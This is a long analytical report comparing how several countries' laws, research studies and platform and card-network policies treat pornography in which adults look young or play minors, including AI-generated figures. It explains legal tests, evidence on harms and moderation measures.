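In the debate transcript published by Westminster Brief, the minister said the government could not support Amendment 265 because it had to "protect the legislative regime that protects actual children from harm". Bertin's version would have put a film of consenting adults under the same statute as images of abused children, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years for making an image. It would also have widened a category of material that services must report to the police, so investigators might have received many reports about performers whose birth dates were already on file.

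Bertin accepted the narrower version. She wanted to outlaw material that imitates child sexual abuse, and Parallel Parliament records her assurance that the exclusions protect "genuinely fanciful depictions involving unambiguously adult participants". The government's press release, *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*, referred to criminalising "adults roleplaying as children", which suggests a wider ban than Parliament enacted.

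### Why the limit is 16

The departments' memorandum notes that sex with someone under 16 is illegal in England, and says the offence covers only portrayals of conduct that would itself be a crime. The same reasoning explains why the Act sets a different limit, 18, for pornography about step-parents and foster parents.

According to the memorandum, officials also thought such images could cause harm by making abuse seem normal, encouraging a sexual interest in children, and lending legitimacy to methods that abusers use, such as telling a child to keep a relationship secret. Children who saw the material might fail to recognise their own abuse or be less likely to report it. Officials described the material as a possible "gateway" to real abuse images, but conceded that evidence of a direct link to contact offences was limited.

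Some of these arguments closely resemble those the US Supreme Court rejected in *Ashcroft*. The British government could rely on them because the European Convention on Human Rights lets states place proportionate restrictions on expression and private life to protect morals and prevent crime. The memorandum points out that people may still keep private recordings of themselves and that producers may still make other pornography.

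An age limit of 16 makes sense if the aim is to match the law on sexual conduct, but it fits poorly with the law on images. A sexual image of a real 17-year-old is CSAM, yet section 67H does not cover an explicit film in which a 24-year-old plays a 17-year-old unless the actor looks under 16. A peer who had backed Bertin told the Lords that she would have preferred a limit of 18. She said ministers thought a wider offence would be hard to operate and would put too much pressure on the police.

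This part of the law may change. The minister promised to look at material that would be illegal offline but that the new offences don't cover, including pornography that suggests someone is under 18. According to the Westminster Brief transcript, she committed the government to acting on the result, through regulation or legislation. The Act also requires a review, within 12 months of its passing, of how services verify the age and consent of people in pornography, and lets ministers impose duties afterwards. The Lords had wanted to go further immediately. A rejected amendment, set out in the House of Lords' *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have made it a crime to publish pornography without verifying that everyone in it was an adult.

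### Does section 67H cover synthetic people?

A photorealistic image of a synthetic person can fall within the offence, because the 2008 Act covers images produced by any means and the test is whether a reasonable person would think the people shown are real. The Ministry of Justice says the new offences cover people who "appear, to a reasonable person, to be real". When Levitt introduced the related ban on strangulation pornography, she said that AI-generated images would count if the people in them looked real, according to Parallel Parliament.

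A late change to the wording makes this less certain for images that carry an AI label. In the government's first draft, the reasonable person decided whether the people were real from the image alone. Under the amendments in the House of Lords list, the reasonable person also considers associated sound and information. If an image is clearly labelled as AI-generated, a reasonable person may conclude that nobody in it is real, and the image would then fall outside section 67H. Levitt's remark about the strangulation offence does not resolve this uncertainty, because that offence kept the older wording.

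A saved prompt can support one of the law's conditions while undermining another. Suppose a user's prompt gives the age as 15, but the generated figure looks 18. Prosecutors might want to use the prompt to show that the figure is pretending to be under 16, but it also shows that the figure is synthetic. No appeal court has yet had time to resolve this conflict.

A label would make little difference to how the law treats a synthetic figure who looks like a child. The 1978 Act already covers pseudo-photographs, which are computer-made images that appear to be photographs. If the image conveys the impression that the person shown is under 18, the law treats it as showing a child, even if the figure has some adult physical characteristics. The uncertainty about labels therefore mainly affects synthetic figures who look adult but whom a caption or prompt describes as under 16.

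Under the 1978 Act, an ordinary photograph counts as one of a child if the evidence as a whole shows that the person was under 18. In *R v Land*, the Court of Appeal held that jurors can judge this without an expert. But a performer who proves she was an adult is not a child under the Act, however young she looks, and Bertin wanted to remove this limit. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 contains a separate offence for drawings. The offence uses the same "impression conveyed" test, covers imaginary children, and applies only if the image is pornographic, grossly offensive and sexual in specified ways.

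### Canada and the reasonable observer

Canada has had a law like Bertin's for decades. Its Criminal Code covers visual material showing explicit sexual activity by a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18. It also covers some written and audio material, including text that mainly describes, for a sexual purpose, illegal sexual activity with someone under 18.

In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the words "depicted as" set an objective test. A person is depicted as under 18 if a reasonable observer would perceive them that way, whatever the author or owner had in mind. The Court also read "person" to include imaginary people, so the law extends to drawings.

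The Court upheld the ban on possession but read in two exceptions. One protects writing or drawings that a person creates alone and keeps for private use. The other protects recordings of lawful sexual activity that the owner made or appears in, if they are kept only for the participants' own use. England's defence for participants in section 67H resembles the second exception.

Canadian law makes producers responsible for a film's storyline as well as for checking performers' ages, which goes further than the US requirement to keep age records. A producer charged with making child sexual abuse material can use the defence that they believed the performer was an adult only if they took all reasonable steps to find out her age. If she was an adult, they must also have taken all reasonable steps to ensure that the film did not depict her as under 18.

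### Australia and the written word

Australia's federal Criminal Code covers material that depicts a person who "is, or appears to be" under 18 in a sexual pose or activity, if reasonable persons would regard it as offensive in all the circumstances. A parallel rule for descriptions covers someone who is, or is implied to be, under 18, which extends the law to stories told only in words.

Australian courts have interpreted "person" broadly. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a judge of the New South Wales Supreme Court held that the word could include cartoon characters, even though nobody would mistake them for real people. The law is limited somewhat because it covers only material that reasonable persons would find offensive, and courts consider literary or artistic merit when deciding that.

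New South Wales law also covers descriptions of a person who appears or is implied to be a child. This wording is hard to apply to the novel in a 2026 case there, in which an adult character role-plays as a child. A court has to decide whether the prose, read as a whole, implies a child or describes two adults pretending. In England, section 67H would not cover the book because it has no images.

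For a company whose model writes fiction, this difference matters more than any rule about how old a face looks. In Australia, a statement that a character is 18 is relevant evidence, but the wording doesn't make it conclusive.

### Germany and South Korea: how sure an observer must be

Section 184c of Germany's Criminal Code punishes the distribution of pornography involving people aged 14 to 17, and a separate, more serious offence covers children under 14. Shortly after section 184c took effect in 2008, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up complaints that the law threatened lawful films with young-looking adults.

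The Court's reasons narrowed the offence to material in which an objective observer must clearly conclude that a minor is taking part, for instance because the performer looks almost like a child. Doubt about whether a performer is 18 is not enough, so most adults who look 17 to one viewer and 21 to another are outside the offence. German law can also cover the distribution of drawings and text, but possession of fictional material about 14-to-17-year-olds is not an offence under section 184c.

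South Korea reached a similar position through legislation. Its law on sexual offences against children and youth covers people and representations that can be "obviously perceived" as children or youths, defined as those under 19. The National Assembly added "obviously" in 2012 to narrow the rule. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that looking somewhat young is not enough, and that courts should also consider factors such as the person's identity and the circumstances in which the material was made. The law covers drawings and animation but not text alone.

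German and Korean law require that a performer "obviously" look underage, so an image falls outside the appearance-based offence when viewers disagree about the performer's age. This protects more adults who look young, but it would also miss more real 17-year-olds if appearance were the only test. Both countries avoid much of this problem because images of actual minors are illegal regardless of how old they look.

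### France and the EU directive

Article 227-23 of the French Penal Code applies to pornographic images of a person who has the physical appearance of a minor, unless someone establishes that the person was 18 on the day of recording. A film of a young-looking adult is therefore presumed illegal until a good record proves the performer's age. The same article covers representations of minors, and in 2007 France's highest criminal court applied it to drawings of imaginary children.

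For filmed performers, the French rule avoids the weakness of a test based only on appearance, because it does not punish a 24-year-old for looking young. It also gives producers a strong reason to keep records. But someone who receives a file without its records may be unable to prove the performer's age, even if the producer could do so in minutes.

The EU directive of 2011 lets member states choose among these approaches. Its definition covers visual material depicting "any person appearing to be a child", meaning under 18, in sexually explicit conduct, as well as realistic images of a child. But under Article 5(7), each country may decide whether the offences apply when the person who appeared to be a child was in fact 18 or older at the time. A service that meets the directive's minimum can therefore still break the law in a member state that chose not to exempt material showing adults.

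The European Commission proposed a recast of the directive in February 2024, partly to cover AI-generated material more clearly. The Council agreed its position that December, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025. The institutions then began negotiating a common text. Until a new directive takes effect, the 2011 text and the national laws under it apply.

### The tests side by side

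The table gives the main rule in each place. It leaves out general obscenity laws, except for the United States, and most defences.

| Law | Kind of age that counts | Under | Who has to prove what about age | Drawings | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Actual for filmed people, apparent for photorealistic computer images | 18 | Prosecution, but the defendant must prove the defence that everyone was an adult | If obscene | General obscenity law only |
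| UK, photographs (1978 Act) | Actual | 18 | Prosecution, on the evidence as a whole | Only tracings of photographs | No |
| UK, pseudo-photographs (1978 Act) | Apparent | 18 | Prosecution, by the impression conveyed | No | No |
| UK, drawings (2009 Act) | Apparent | 18 | Prosecution, by the impression conveyed | Yes | No |
| England and Wales, section 67H | Apparent, or portrayed if plausible | 16 | Prosecution shows what a reasonable person would think; the defendant proves any defence | No | No, but text can supply the age |
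| Canada | Actual, apparent or portrayed | 18 | Prosecution; a maker who pleads a mistake must have taken all reasonable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, federal | Actual, apparent or portrayed | 18 | Prosecution | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, section 184c | Actual, or clearly apparent | 18 | Prosecution | For distribution | For distribution |
| France, article 227-23 | Actual, with a presumption from appearance | 18 | Proof that the person was 18 rebuts the presumption | Yes | No |
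| South Korea | Actual, or obviously apparent | 19 | Prosecution | Yes | No |
| EU directive of 2011 | Actual or apparent, but states may exempt real adults | 18 | Left to national law | Only realistic images | No |

### One film under each law

A hypothetical explicit film has two performers. One is 24, and viewers estimate her age at anywhere from 16 to 21. In the script, her character is 15 and the setting is ordinary and modern. The producer has a copy of her passport, and the seller describes the film as fiction.

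- In the United States, the film is lawful unless a jury finds it obscene.
- In England and Wales, it probably falls under section 67H, because it isn't fanciful that someone who looks like her could be 15. The passport prevents a conviction for CSAM but not for this offence.
- In Canada, a reasonable observer would probably say that the film depicts her as under 18, so the passport doesn't save it.
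- In Australia, the outcome depends on whether she appears to be under 18 and whether reasonable persons would find the film offensive. The script makes both more likely.
- In France, she may have the appearance of a minor, but the passport rebuts the presumption.
- In Germany and South Korea, viewers disagree about her age, so the film probably fails the requirement of a clear or obvious appearance. The script could still influence a court.

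If the character were 17 and nothing else changed, the film would fall outside section 67H unless a reasonable person would think the performer herself was under 16. The result in Canada would be the same as before. A moderation rule that allows any character aged 16 or over would therefore fit the new English offence but not Canadian law.

If a model generated the same film, there would be no passport to prove anyone's age, so nothing could rebut the French presumption. In the UK, the test under the 1978 Act would be whether the figure gives the impression of being under 18, which is close to the US test for photorealistic computer images. The laws differ sharply on what a real adult may look like or pretend to be, but for a photorealistic generated figure, most of them depend on apparent age.

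## Whether to restrict more than the law requires

A service that operates only in the United States and England can usually host a film in which a 24-year-old plays a 17-year-old. It can also make the film harder to find, or ban it. The case for a ban depends partly on claims about how such material affects viewers, and researchers have hardly tested those claims. It also depends on the risk that real CSAM goes unnoticed among lawful films, a risk the service can reduce by checking performers' ages.

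In *Ashcroft*, the US government had to justify suppressing lawful speech, and it failed. A private company has no such burden. It can refuse material because it finds it distasteful, because review is expensive, or because another country prohibits it. But a company that tells performers its ban protects children is making a factual claim and needs evidence for it.

### The arguments on each side

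People who favour restriction make these claims:

- The material normalises abuse, both for viewers and for children whose abusers show it to them.
- It leads some viewers to CSAM.
- It gives cover to real CSAM. On a site with thousands of films of adults who look 16, moderators are less likely to notice a film of a real 16-year-old.

Opponents reply, as the Court did in *Ashcroft*, that no child is abused to make the material. They add that adults who look young would lose work and a means of expression, and that a broad rule would take up time that moderators could spend on cases involving real children.

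The loss to performers depends on whether the rule uses portrayed age or apparent age. A rule about portrayed age excludes certain roles, so a 24-year-old performer who looks young can take a different part, but a rule about apparent age excludes her altogether because she can't change her face. Some groups would also lose more than others, since age estimates are less accurate for them.

The arguments about normalisation and escalation need evidence of how the material affects viewers. The argument about cover concerns what a moderator can tell from a file, so it would hold even if the material never changed anyone's attitudes.

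### A laboratory test of viewers' associations

Paul and Linz (2008), in *The effects of exposure to virtual child pornography on viewer cognitions*, tested the claims about viewers in a laboratory. Some of the men and women in the experiment saw lawful pornography with models who looked underage (the "virtual child pornography" of the title), and others saw pornography with models who looked adult.

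The participants also saw non-sexual pictures of girls and then did a word-recognition task, in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a real word. People usually respond faster when something they have just seen has brought a related idea to mind.

After the pictures of girls, participants who had seen the young-looking models recognised sexual words faster than those who had seen adult pornography. The older the models had looked, the longer participants took. Paul and Linz interpreted this as evidence that the material had linked children with sex in viewers' minds.

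They had also predicted that these participants would think such pornography was more common and more popular, but the participants gave lower estimates than the other groups. If "normalising" means making something seem widespread, this result counts against the claim, although a person can think something is rare and still approve of it.

The experiment is good evidence of a short-term mental association but much weaker evidence of a change in desire, since viewers may have responded faster only because they had noticed that the models looked like girls. Reaction times measured in one session can't show whether the association lasts, or whether anyone later looks for CSAM or abuses a child.

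### From viewing to offending

The Supreme Court had little research on offending to consider when it decided *Ashcroft*. *Drawing the Line on Virtual Child Pornography* (Malamuth and Huppin, 2007) reports that Congress had relied on testimony from clinicians and government agents, who spoke mostly from their own experience with offenders. One psychiatrist told senators that the overwhelming majority of pedophiles used child pornography to stimulate themselves.

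Malamuth and Huppin set out to review a much wider range of research, but they knew of no study of how people use virtual material or how it affects them, so they assumed that findings about images of real children would carry over. That is reasonable for computer images that viewers can't tell from photographs of children. Applying those findings to a film in which a recognisable adult plays a 17-year-old is a much larger step.

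Researchers have asked for whom the material is a risk factor, which is a better question than whether it affects everyone. A study of ordinary viewers could find no average effect even if the material increased the danger from a few people already inclined to offend. A platform can't easily act on this because it doesn't know which users those people are.

Testimony about what offenders watch doesn't tell a platform how many of its viewers are offenders. Suppose that, out of a million adults, 200,000 watch lawful material that signals youth and 1,000 have viewed CSAM. Suppose also that 800 of those 1,000 watch the lawful material. These invented figures give:

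| | Have viewed CSAM | Have not | Share who have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the lawful material | 800 | 199,200 | 0.4% |
| Do not watch it | 200 | 799,800 | 0.025% |

An investigator would find that 80% of people who had viewed CSAM also watched the lawful material, and that viewers of the lawful material were 16 times as likely as other adults to have viewed CSAM. Yet 99.6% of viewers of the lawful material had not viewed CSAM. The table would look the same if the lawful material had led people to CSAM, or if people with an existing interest in children had looked for both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure people's interests at the start and follow them for years.

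In *Creating a Safer World*, the report of Britain's Independent Pornography Review, Bertin (2025) acknowledges that no long-term studies show that pornography changes sexual behaviour, mainly, she says, because nobody has commissioned them. She asked whether pornography in which adults role-play as children could encourage an interest in CSAM, and found limited evidence. Police and child-safety specialists told her they feared it could. Some also worried that abusers use the material to persuade a child that abuse is normal. The children's charity Barnardo's described abusers using pornography about step-families in this way.

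The review's chapter on harms shows only that practitioners have raised the concern that perpetrators use such role-play material to permit abuse. The foreword goes further, stating that "evidence shows" they do. The accounts deserve weight because practitioners work with cases that surveys rarely reach. But the accounts don't show how often abusers use the material this way, or whether an abuser without it would use something else.

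Bertin also cites a review commissioned by the government in 2020, which found that using pornography, especially violent pornography, is associated with harmful attitudes towards women. That finding concerns pornography in general, so it is little evidence of whether a young-looking performer adds to the risk. Alan McKee, a researcher who gave evidence to Bertin, warned that work in this field has often confused correlation with causation.

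### What sites promote to new visitors

Researchers know more about how sites present this material than about how it affects people. In *Sexual violence as a sexual script in mainstream online pornography*, Vera-Gray, McGlynn and colleagues (2021) used software to copy the landing pages of the UK's three most visited pornography sites every hour for six months in 2017–18. The software didn't click on anything, so that the sites would treat it as a new visitor. After removing duplicates and video titles they couldn't analyse, the researchers had 131,738 left.

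One in eight titles described sexual violence, as the World Health Organization defines it. The largest group described sex between family members. The most common word in the collection was a general word for a teenager, which appeared in 10,149 titles, or 7.7%. The researchers considered it too ambiguous to show that a title described someone below the age of consent. They instead counted titles that referred to school or called the person very young, and excluded those that made clear the people were adults or the scene was a fantasy. This left at most 782 titles, about 0.6% of the total.

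Going by those two figures, a rule that sent every title with the general word to a reviewer would have produced about 13 times as many cases as one limited to the narrower wording. Many would have been accurately titled films of adults aged 18 or 19. Even with the narrower search, people had to read the results and discard irrelevant ones. The researchers were judging only titles, but a moderator would often have to watch the video too.

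Vera-Gray and colleagues argue that popular sites help shape what the public regards as ordinary sex, and so where people draw the boundary between sex and violence. They do not claim that a video title makes a viewer do anything. This is a more careful version of the normalisation argument, but their count can't confirm it, because they studied what sites displayed and not what viewers came to believe.

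The method is also limited because a title can misdescribe a film, and the count leaves out films with young-looking performers if their titles don't mention youth. The researchers expected to have missed some relevant titles because of misspellings and unusual wording. The data are also old, and large sites have since changed how they operate. When Bertin looked at several home pages in October 2024, youth-themed and step-family titles were still prominent, but she did not count them.

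### What each measure needs in order to be justified

A service can choose from several measures, which impose very different costs on adults.

| Measure | What has to be true | Main cost to adults |
|---|---|---|
| Allow with age records | The service can reliably match a genuine document to the performer and the recording date | Paperwork and loss of privacy |
| Label | Someone has verified the age on the label, and viewers notice it | Small |
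| Keep out of recommendations | The site's own promotion puts the material in front of people who didn't ask for it | Less visibility, and probably less income |
| Warn on search | The list of terms is accurate, and the warning changes behaviour instead of moving it to another site | Alarm for people whose searches were lawful |
| Remove | The material does harm that milder measures would not prevent, or reviewers can't separate it from CSAM | Loss of lawful work and expression |

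The case for age records is the strongest because it doesn't depend on any theory about viewers. If a site has checked that a performer was 24, her film can't be CSAM, and it is much harder for an uploader to pass off a real minor as another young-looking adult. Bertin heard that some platforms lack robust checks on performers' age and consent. She also describes a stricter site, MakeLoveNotPorn, which hosts videos made by its users. It requires two government-issued identity documents, and its staff watch every frame before publication. A small, curated site can do this more easily than one that receives thousands of uploads a day, and no site can check the age of a synthetic person.

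Labels are easy to add, but they depend on records of performers' ages. Some platforms mark youth-themed categories as 18+, though Bertin says this is not standard practice. If nobody has checked the performer's age, the label is based only on the uploader's claim and may reassure viewers of a film that shows a minor. A verified label confirms that the performer is an adult but doesn't address a script that makes her character 15.

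Keeping material out of recommendations requires less evidence of harm than removing it, because adults who want it can still find it. The landing-page study showed that sites chose to display youth-themed titles to people who had not searched for anything. Bertin recommends that the industry agree on a "watch-list" of content that sites would not promote on home pages to first-time users. She suspects that recommendation systems also shape what people want to watch, but concedes that this argument draws on research into social media companies and is not conclusive for pornography sites. The measure is still a reasonable precaution, though services should acknowledge that performers may lose some of their audience.

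### Warnings on Pornhub in the UK

Of these measures, only search warnings have had a large field evaluation, although it concerned searches for CSAM. In February 2021, Pornhub began showing UK users a warning if they entered a term that its owner, Aylo, associated with CSAM. The warning directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity. A chatbot appeared alongside the warning from March 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation, which developed the chatbot, puts Aylo's list at more than 28,000 terms in its summary, *reThink chatbot evaluation*.

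Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, analysed search data from July 2021 to August 2023. Fewer searches triggered the warning as time passed, and a comparison of three Julys suggests that the chatbot contributed:

| Month | Warning | Chatbot | Searches triggering a warning, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | On | Not yet introduced | 101 |
| July 2022 | On | On | 80 |
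| July 2023 | On, with new wording | Off from 6 July | 88 |

The rate was about a fifth lower with the chatbot running and rose by about 9% when it was off. But the months in each comparison are a year apart, and Aylo had no comparison group of users who never saw the chatbot. The July 2023 rate was well below the July 2021 rate even though the chatbot was off for most of July 2023, so something else must have lowered it as well. The data begin after the warning began, so the evaluation can't show how much the warning achieved.

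About 82% of the 2.2 million sessions that triggered a warning between May 2022 and April 2023 triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that many of these users stopped making such searches. Others may have entered a term by accident, ended their visit or gone to another site, which the researchers could not track. One person can also account for several sessions, because changing device or opening a private window starts a new one. In 5,637 sessions, users kept making such searches despite repeated warnings.

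Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, about 68 calls or chats, and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, or roughly one visit for every 5,700 appearances. Requests for information fell over time. The benefit could still be large for the few who asked for help to change their behaviour.

In more than a third of the sessions with a warning, the user's first action on the site was a search that triggered it. These users generally stayed and watched about as many videos as other people who received a warning. This bears on the old argument about whether lawful material replaces CSAM or leads to it, but can't settle it, because the researchers did not establish whether the lawful videos satisfied an interest in children or sustained it, or what the users watched elsewhere.

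The warnings also reached people who may not have been looking for anything illegal. Scanlan and colleagues found that some of Aylo's terms were ambiguous. Some distressed callers feared arrest, and some people angrily told the chatbot that they had searched for nothing illegal.

That would matter more if a service extended warnings to lawful adult content that signals youth. The service could not use the same message, because it would be telling adults that a lawful search was a crime. It might instead explain that it verifies performers' ages and tell people where to get help if their sexual interests worry them. The Pornhub results give some reason to try this, but not to expect the same fall in searches.

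### When removal is justified

Bertin would allow youth-themed pornographic videos that clearly label the performers as verified adults and have no harmful, suggestive titles. But she would prohibit anything that the BBFC, the British film classifier, would refuse for sale on disc. That includes material "likely to encourage an interest in sexually abusive activity", which may cover adults role-playing as minors.

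Her argument for consistency is reasonable, since it is odd that a website can show a film for free when a shop can't sell it. But consistency doesn't show that the BBFC's standard is right, and applying it requires a prediction about viewers that the research can't yet support. Two reviewers who agree on what a film contains could still disagree about whether it is likely to encourage an interest in abuse. A rule about the film's contents, such as whether the script gives a character's age as under 18, is easier to apply.

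A service can defend removing films that portray a minor in an ordinary, believable setting, even without proof that they cause offences. It can say that it doesn't want to profit from imitations of child abuse, and that the possible harm to children outweighs the loss of one kind of role. A company should present this as a judgement about values and risk. The same reasoning doesn't justify removing a film because a verified adult playing an adult looks young. That film doesn't imitate abuse, and the site already knows it isn't CSAM. The remaining argument is that the performer's appearance might affect some viewers, and the best direct evidence for that is a difference in how quickly people recognised words.

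## What hosting platforms and payment networks prohibit

Several of the largest services would take down an adult film in which a verified 24-year-old plays a 17-year-old, although such a film is usually lawful in the United States. Their rules cover fictional minors as well as real ones, including those in drawings and text. Companies publish much less about how they treat verified adult performers who simply look young.

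Meta removes most sexual imagery of adults from Facebook and Instagram, while X and Reddit allow it under conditions. Aylo owns Pornhub, YouPorn, RedTube and more than 100 other pornography sites, according to CADE's *FTC and Utah take action against Pornhub operators over child abuse*. OnlyFans lets individual creators sell access to their own material. Sites that accept Mastercard or Visa must meet the card networks' conditions.

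### Who asks for proof of age

Mastercard asks adult sites for more proof than US law does, including sites that only store what users upload, which the federal record-keeping law does not cover. *Protecting our network, protecting you* (Verdeschi, 2021) announced that banks would have to certify that sellers of adult content have effective controls. A site needs documented proof of age and identity for everyone shown and everyone who uploads. It must also review content before publication, resolve complaints about illegal or non-consensual material within seven working days, and let people who appear in a video appeal for its removal.

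OnlyFans requires a selfie and photo identification from anyone opening a creator's account, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. The Week's *What you can and can’t share on OnlyFans* says that other people who appear in a creator's material must also be OnlyFans users and give permission. Hwb cites research suggesting that people under 18 have still managed to open accounts and share content. Aylo must verify performers' ages and remove unverified content under a 2025 settlement with US authorities, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pornhub to pay $5 million, implement new safeguards in child-exploitation case*.

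X allows adult nudity and sexual behaviour that people produced and distributed consensually, if the post is labelled and not prominently displayed. When X formalised this policy in 2024, the trade journalist Heygate noted that the company gave no details of how it would verify consent. X's *Child safety* (2024) does not mention proof of age. These rules do not specify what evidence would be enough for a moderator reviewing a video of a stranger who might be 17 or 22.

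### Adults who look young and adults who play minors

X's policy and RedTube's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Policy* (2026, text dated October 2024) both define a child as anyone under 18. Neither addresses verified adults who look younger. Read literally, the policies don't apply to these adults because they are not children.

A 24-year-old performer who looks younger may still have her uploads flagged. RedTube uses age-estimation software on uploads, and human moderators review everything before publication. OnlyFans told Ofcom that it evaluates more than 300,000 media files a day, using software filters and human reviewers. If software flags the performer, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer can see her age records and has instructions to rely on them. RedTube's policy guarantees neither, and the company reserves the right to remove anything at its sole discretion.

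The rules on portrayed age are clearer. RedTube forbids content depicting a child who is "real, fictional, or animated". This appears to ban a film about a 17-year-old character even if the performer is 24, because the character is a fictional child. Pornhub's terms similarly banned depictions of anyone under 18, "whether real or simulated", and set a higher limit where the age of majority is higher, according to an openparliament.ca transcript of a Canadian committee hearing at which a questioner read them out.

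RedTube's rules have no equivalent of the exclusion for "fanciful" pretence in England's section 67H. A moderator therefore has to decide whether an obviously 45-year-old performer in a school uniform "depicts a child". One moderator could reasonably decide that the performer does, because the character is a child, and another that the performer doesn't, because no viewer would believe it.

OnlyFans prohibits content that includes, shows or refers to anyone under 18, according to The Week. The rule is easy to apply to a script that gives a character's age as 17. Taken literally, though, it is far too broad, because a creator would break it by mentioning her young son in passing.

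In 2023 Reddit introduced a policy that explicitly covered "sexual role-play where an adult might assume the role of a minor", according to NCOSE (2023), a US group that campaigns against pornography and had pressed Reddit to act. The phrase appeared among examples of predatory behaviour, so it clearly applies to users who act out such a scene in messages or comments. It is less certain that Reddit meant it to cover commercial films.

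X bans depictions of a child in sexual acts, as well as fantasies about child sexual exploitation. It doesn't specify whether the performer's age or the character's age determines who counts as a child.

### Characters with no birth date

All four companies that publish a rule on drawings include fictional minors:

- Meta covers "non-real depictions with a human likeness", such as art, AI-generated content, fictional characters and dolls.
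- X covers text, illustrations and computer-generated media, including the output of generative AI.
- RedTube covers text, illustrated images and computer-generated images, although one of its guidelines refers to "realistic depictions of a human child", which leaves some doubt about crude cartoons.
- Reddit has covered fantasy content, including anime, since 2018. Loveridge (2018), in *Reddit's New Pornography Rules Includes Ban of 'Fantasy' Minor Content*, reported that an image could break the rule even if the character was fully clothed.

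A platform that bans drawings of minors needs a way to decide how old a drawn character is. Reddit told one user that it first tries to check the age of known anime characters in the original work. DualShockers' *DDLC Community Safe as Reddit Backtracks Policy on Art Censorship* interpreted this to mean that users may draw any character who is an adult in the original work.

This gives moderators a fact to look up, which makes their decisions more consistent. But an author can assign any age to a character, however childlike the drawing. A service that relied only on the age given in the source work could leave up drawings that are illegal in Britain, where the test is the impression the image conveys.

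OnlyFans lets creators post AI-generated or AI-altered material only if it clearly features the verified creator and is labeled, according to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*. This excludes wholly invented people, so every permitted image depicts a real person with identity documents. Those documents don't help if the software has made a 30-year-old creator look 15, because they establish the creator's actual age, not how old the creator looks in the image.

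### Titles, tags and penalties

RedTube applies its ban to titles, descriptions, comments, messages and usernames. The company keeps lists of banned search words, titles and tags, and checks transcripts of uploaded videos against its list of banned words. The transcript check can catch a character's age if an actor says it, but not an age suggested only by costume or setting.

The card networks also restrict marketing. Segpay, a payment company that serves adult sites, reports that Mastercard bars sites from using marketing or search terms that give the impression of child exploitation material. In a separate article, Segpay describes a similar Visa rule. A card network can make a site change how it advertises a film, even though Congress, after *Ashcroft*, can't make the film illegal because of how someone advertised it.

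Titles matter less on OnlyFans because it has no site-wide keyword search, so fans need a direct link or a username to find a creator. Fanvue, a competitor, still restricts what new visitors see. Its *API Access & Usage Policy Updates* (2026) prohibits "age-baiting language" in profile pictures, banners, introductory videos and public biographies. This rule limits how creators advertise themselves but doesn't exclude anyone for having a young-looking face.

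The penalties differ, and the differences could affect innocent performers. X immediately and permanently suspends most users who break its rule on child sexual exploitation, though for certain violations it may only require them to delete the post. It also reports accounts to NCMEC for content "depicting or promoting" such exploitation. RedTube removes CSAM, bans the uploader and reports "apparent CSAM". Its description of CSAM includes text and illustrations, so it is unclear whether RedTube would report a film in which a verified adult plays a fictional minor. Both companies could avoid false reports if their rules separated child sexual exploitation from fiction performed by verified adults.

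### The answers side by side

In this table, "not addressed" means that a detailed policy omits the question, and "not settled" means that a shorter statement of the company's rule does not answer it.

| Company and date of rule | Proof of age before publication | Does apparent age matter despite proof? | Adults playing minors | Drawings and text | Titles and tags | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
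| Meta, undated, online in March 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled, but most sexual imagery is banned | Both covered | Not settled | Not settled |
| X, May 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed for performers; exploitation fantasies banned | Both covered | Text covered; tags not addressed | Usually permanent suspension |
| Reddit, 2018 and July 2023 | Not settled | Not settled | Sexual role-play as a minor banned | Drawings and comments covered | Not settled | Not settled |
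| Aylo (RedTube), October 2024 | Required by the 2025 settlement | Not addressed | Banned, on the natural reading | Both covered | Both covered | Removal, and a ban for uploading CSAM |
| OnlyFans, undated | Creators show identification | Not settled | Probably banned | Text covered; drawings not settled | Probably covered | Decided case by case |
| Mastercard, April 2021 and June 2025 | Required for everyone shown | Not settled | Not named, but Mastercard may refuse any material | Images covered; text at its discretion | Marketing and search terms covered | Penalties for the bank; the site may go on a warning list |
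| Visa, April 2023 | Review required; proof of age not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Marketing and search terms covered | Visa can end the site's card agreement |

Some of these rules have probably changed since the dates given. *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*, by the compliance company LegitScript, reports that Visa has begun enforcing updated standards for adult content.

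### Why the companies differ

The law explains what these policies have in common better than it explains how they differ. Meta applies the same policies around the world, and a company that wants one global rule has to consider the strictest large market it serves. A rule based only on US law would permit some films, drawings and writing that are criminal in Canada or Australia. An age limit of 18 also makes a global rule simpler.

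Their business models help explain why Meta and OnlyFans have such different rules. Meta sells advertising to ordinary companies, and few of them want their products shown next to pornography. Meta removes nearly all of it, so it rarely has to decide whether a verified adult looks too young. Age still affects what Meta reports to NCMEC, which is why its past instruction to treat people of uncertain age as adults mattered. OnlyFans told a UK parliamentary committee in written evidence that it sells no user data to advertisers. It earns its money from fans who pay by card, so it depends heavily on banks. Hwb says the sexual content is why neither Apple nor Google carries the OnlyFans app in its store.

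According to Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025), members of the US Federal Trade Commission, Aylo charges for access to its paid sites and earns advertising revenue from its free ones, where new videos attract visitors and so increase that revenue. This gives the company a reason to accept many uploads quickly. Checking every performer's age slows uploads, which helps explain why not all adult sites adopted such checks on their own.

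Advertising alone can't explain X's policy, since X sells ads and still allows pornography. Heygate cites a 2022 Reuters report that adult content made up about 13% of posts on the site. A ban would have removed a large amount of what users came to see. X instead chose to label the material and restrict who can view it. Deseret News (2024) reported that the new rules block access for users under 18 and for adults who prefer not to see it.

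### How a card rule reaches a website

A card network normally deals with a subscription site through an acquirer, the bank that collects card payments for the site. There is often a payment processor between the bank and the site. The network imposes its conditions on the bank, and the bank passes them down.

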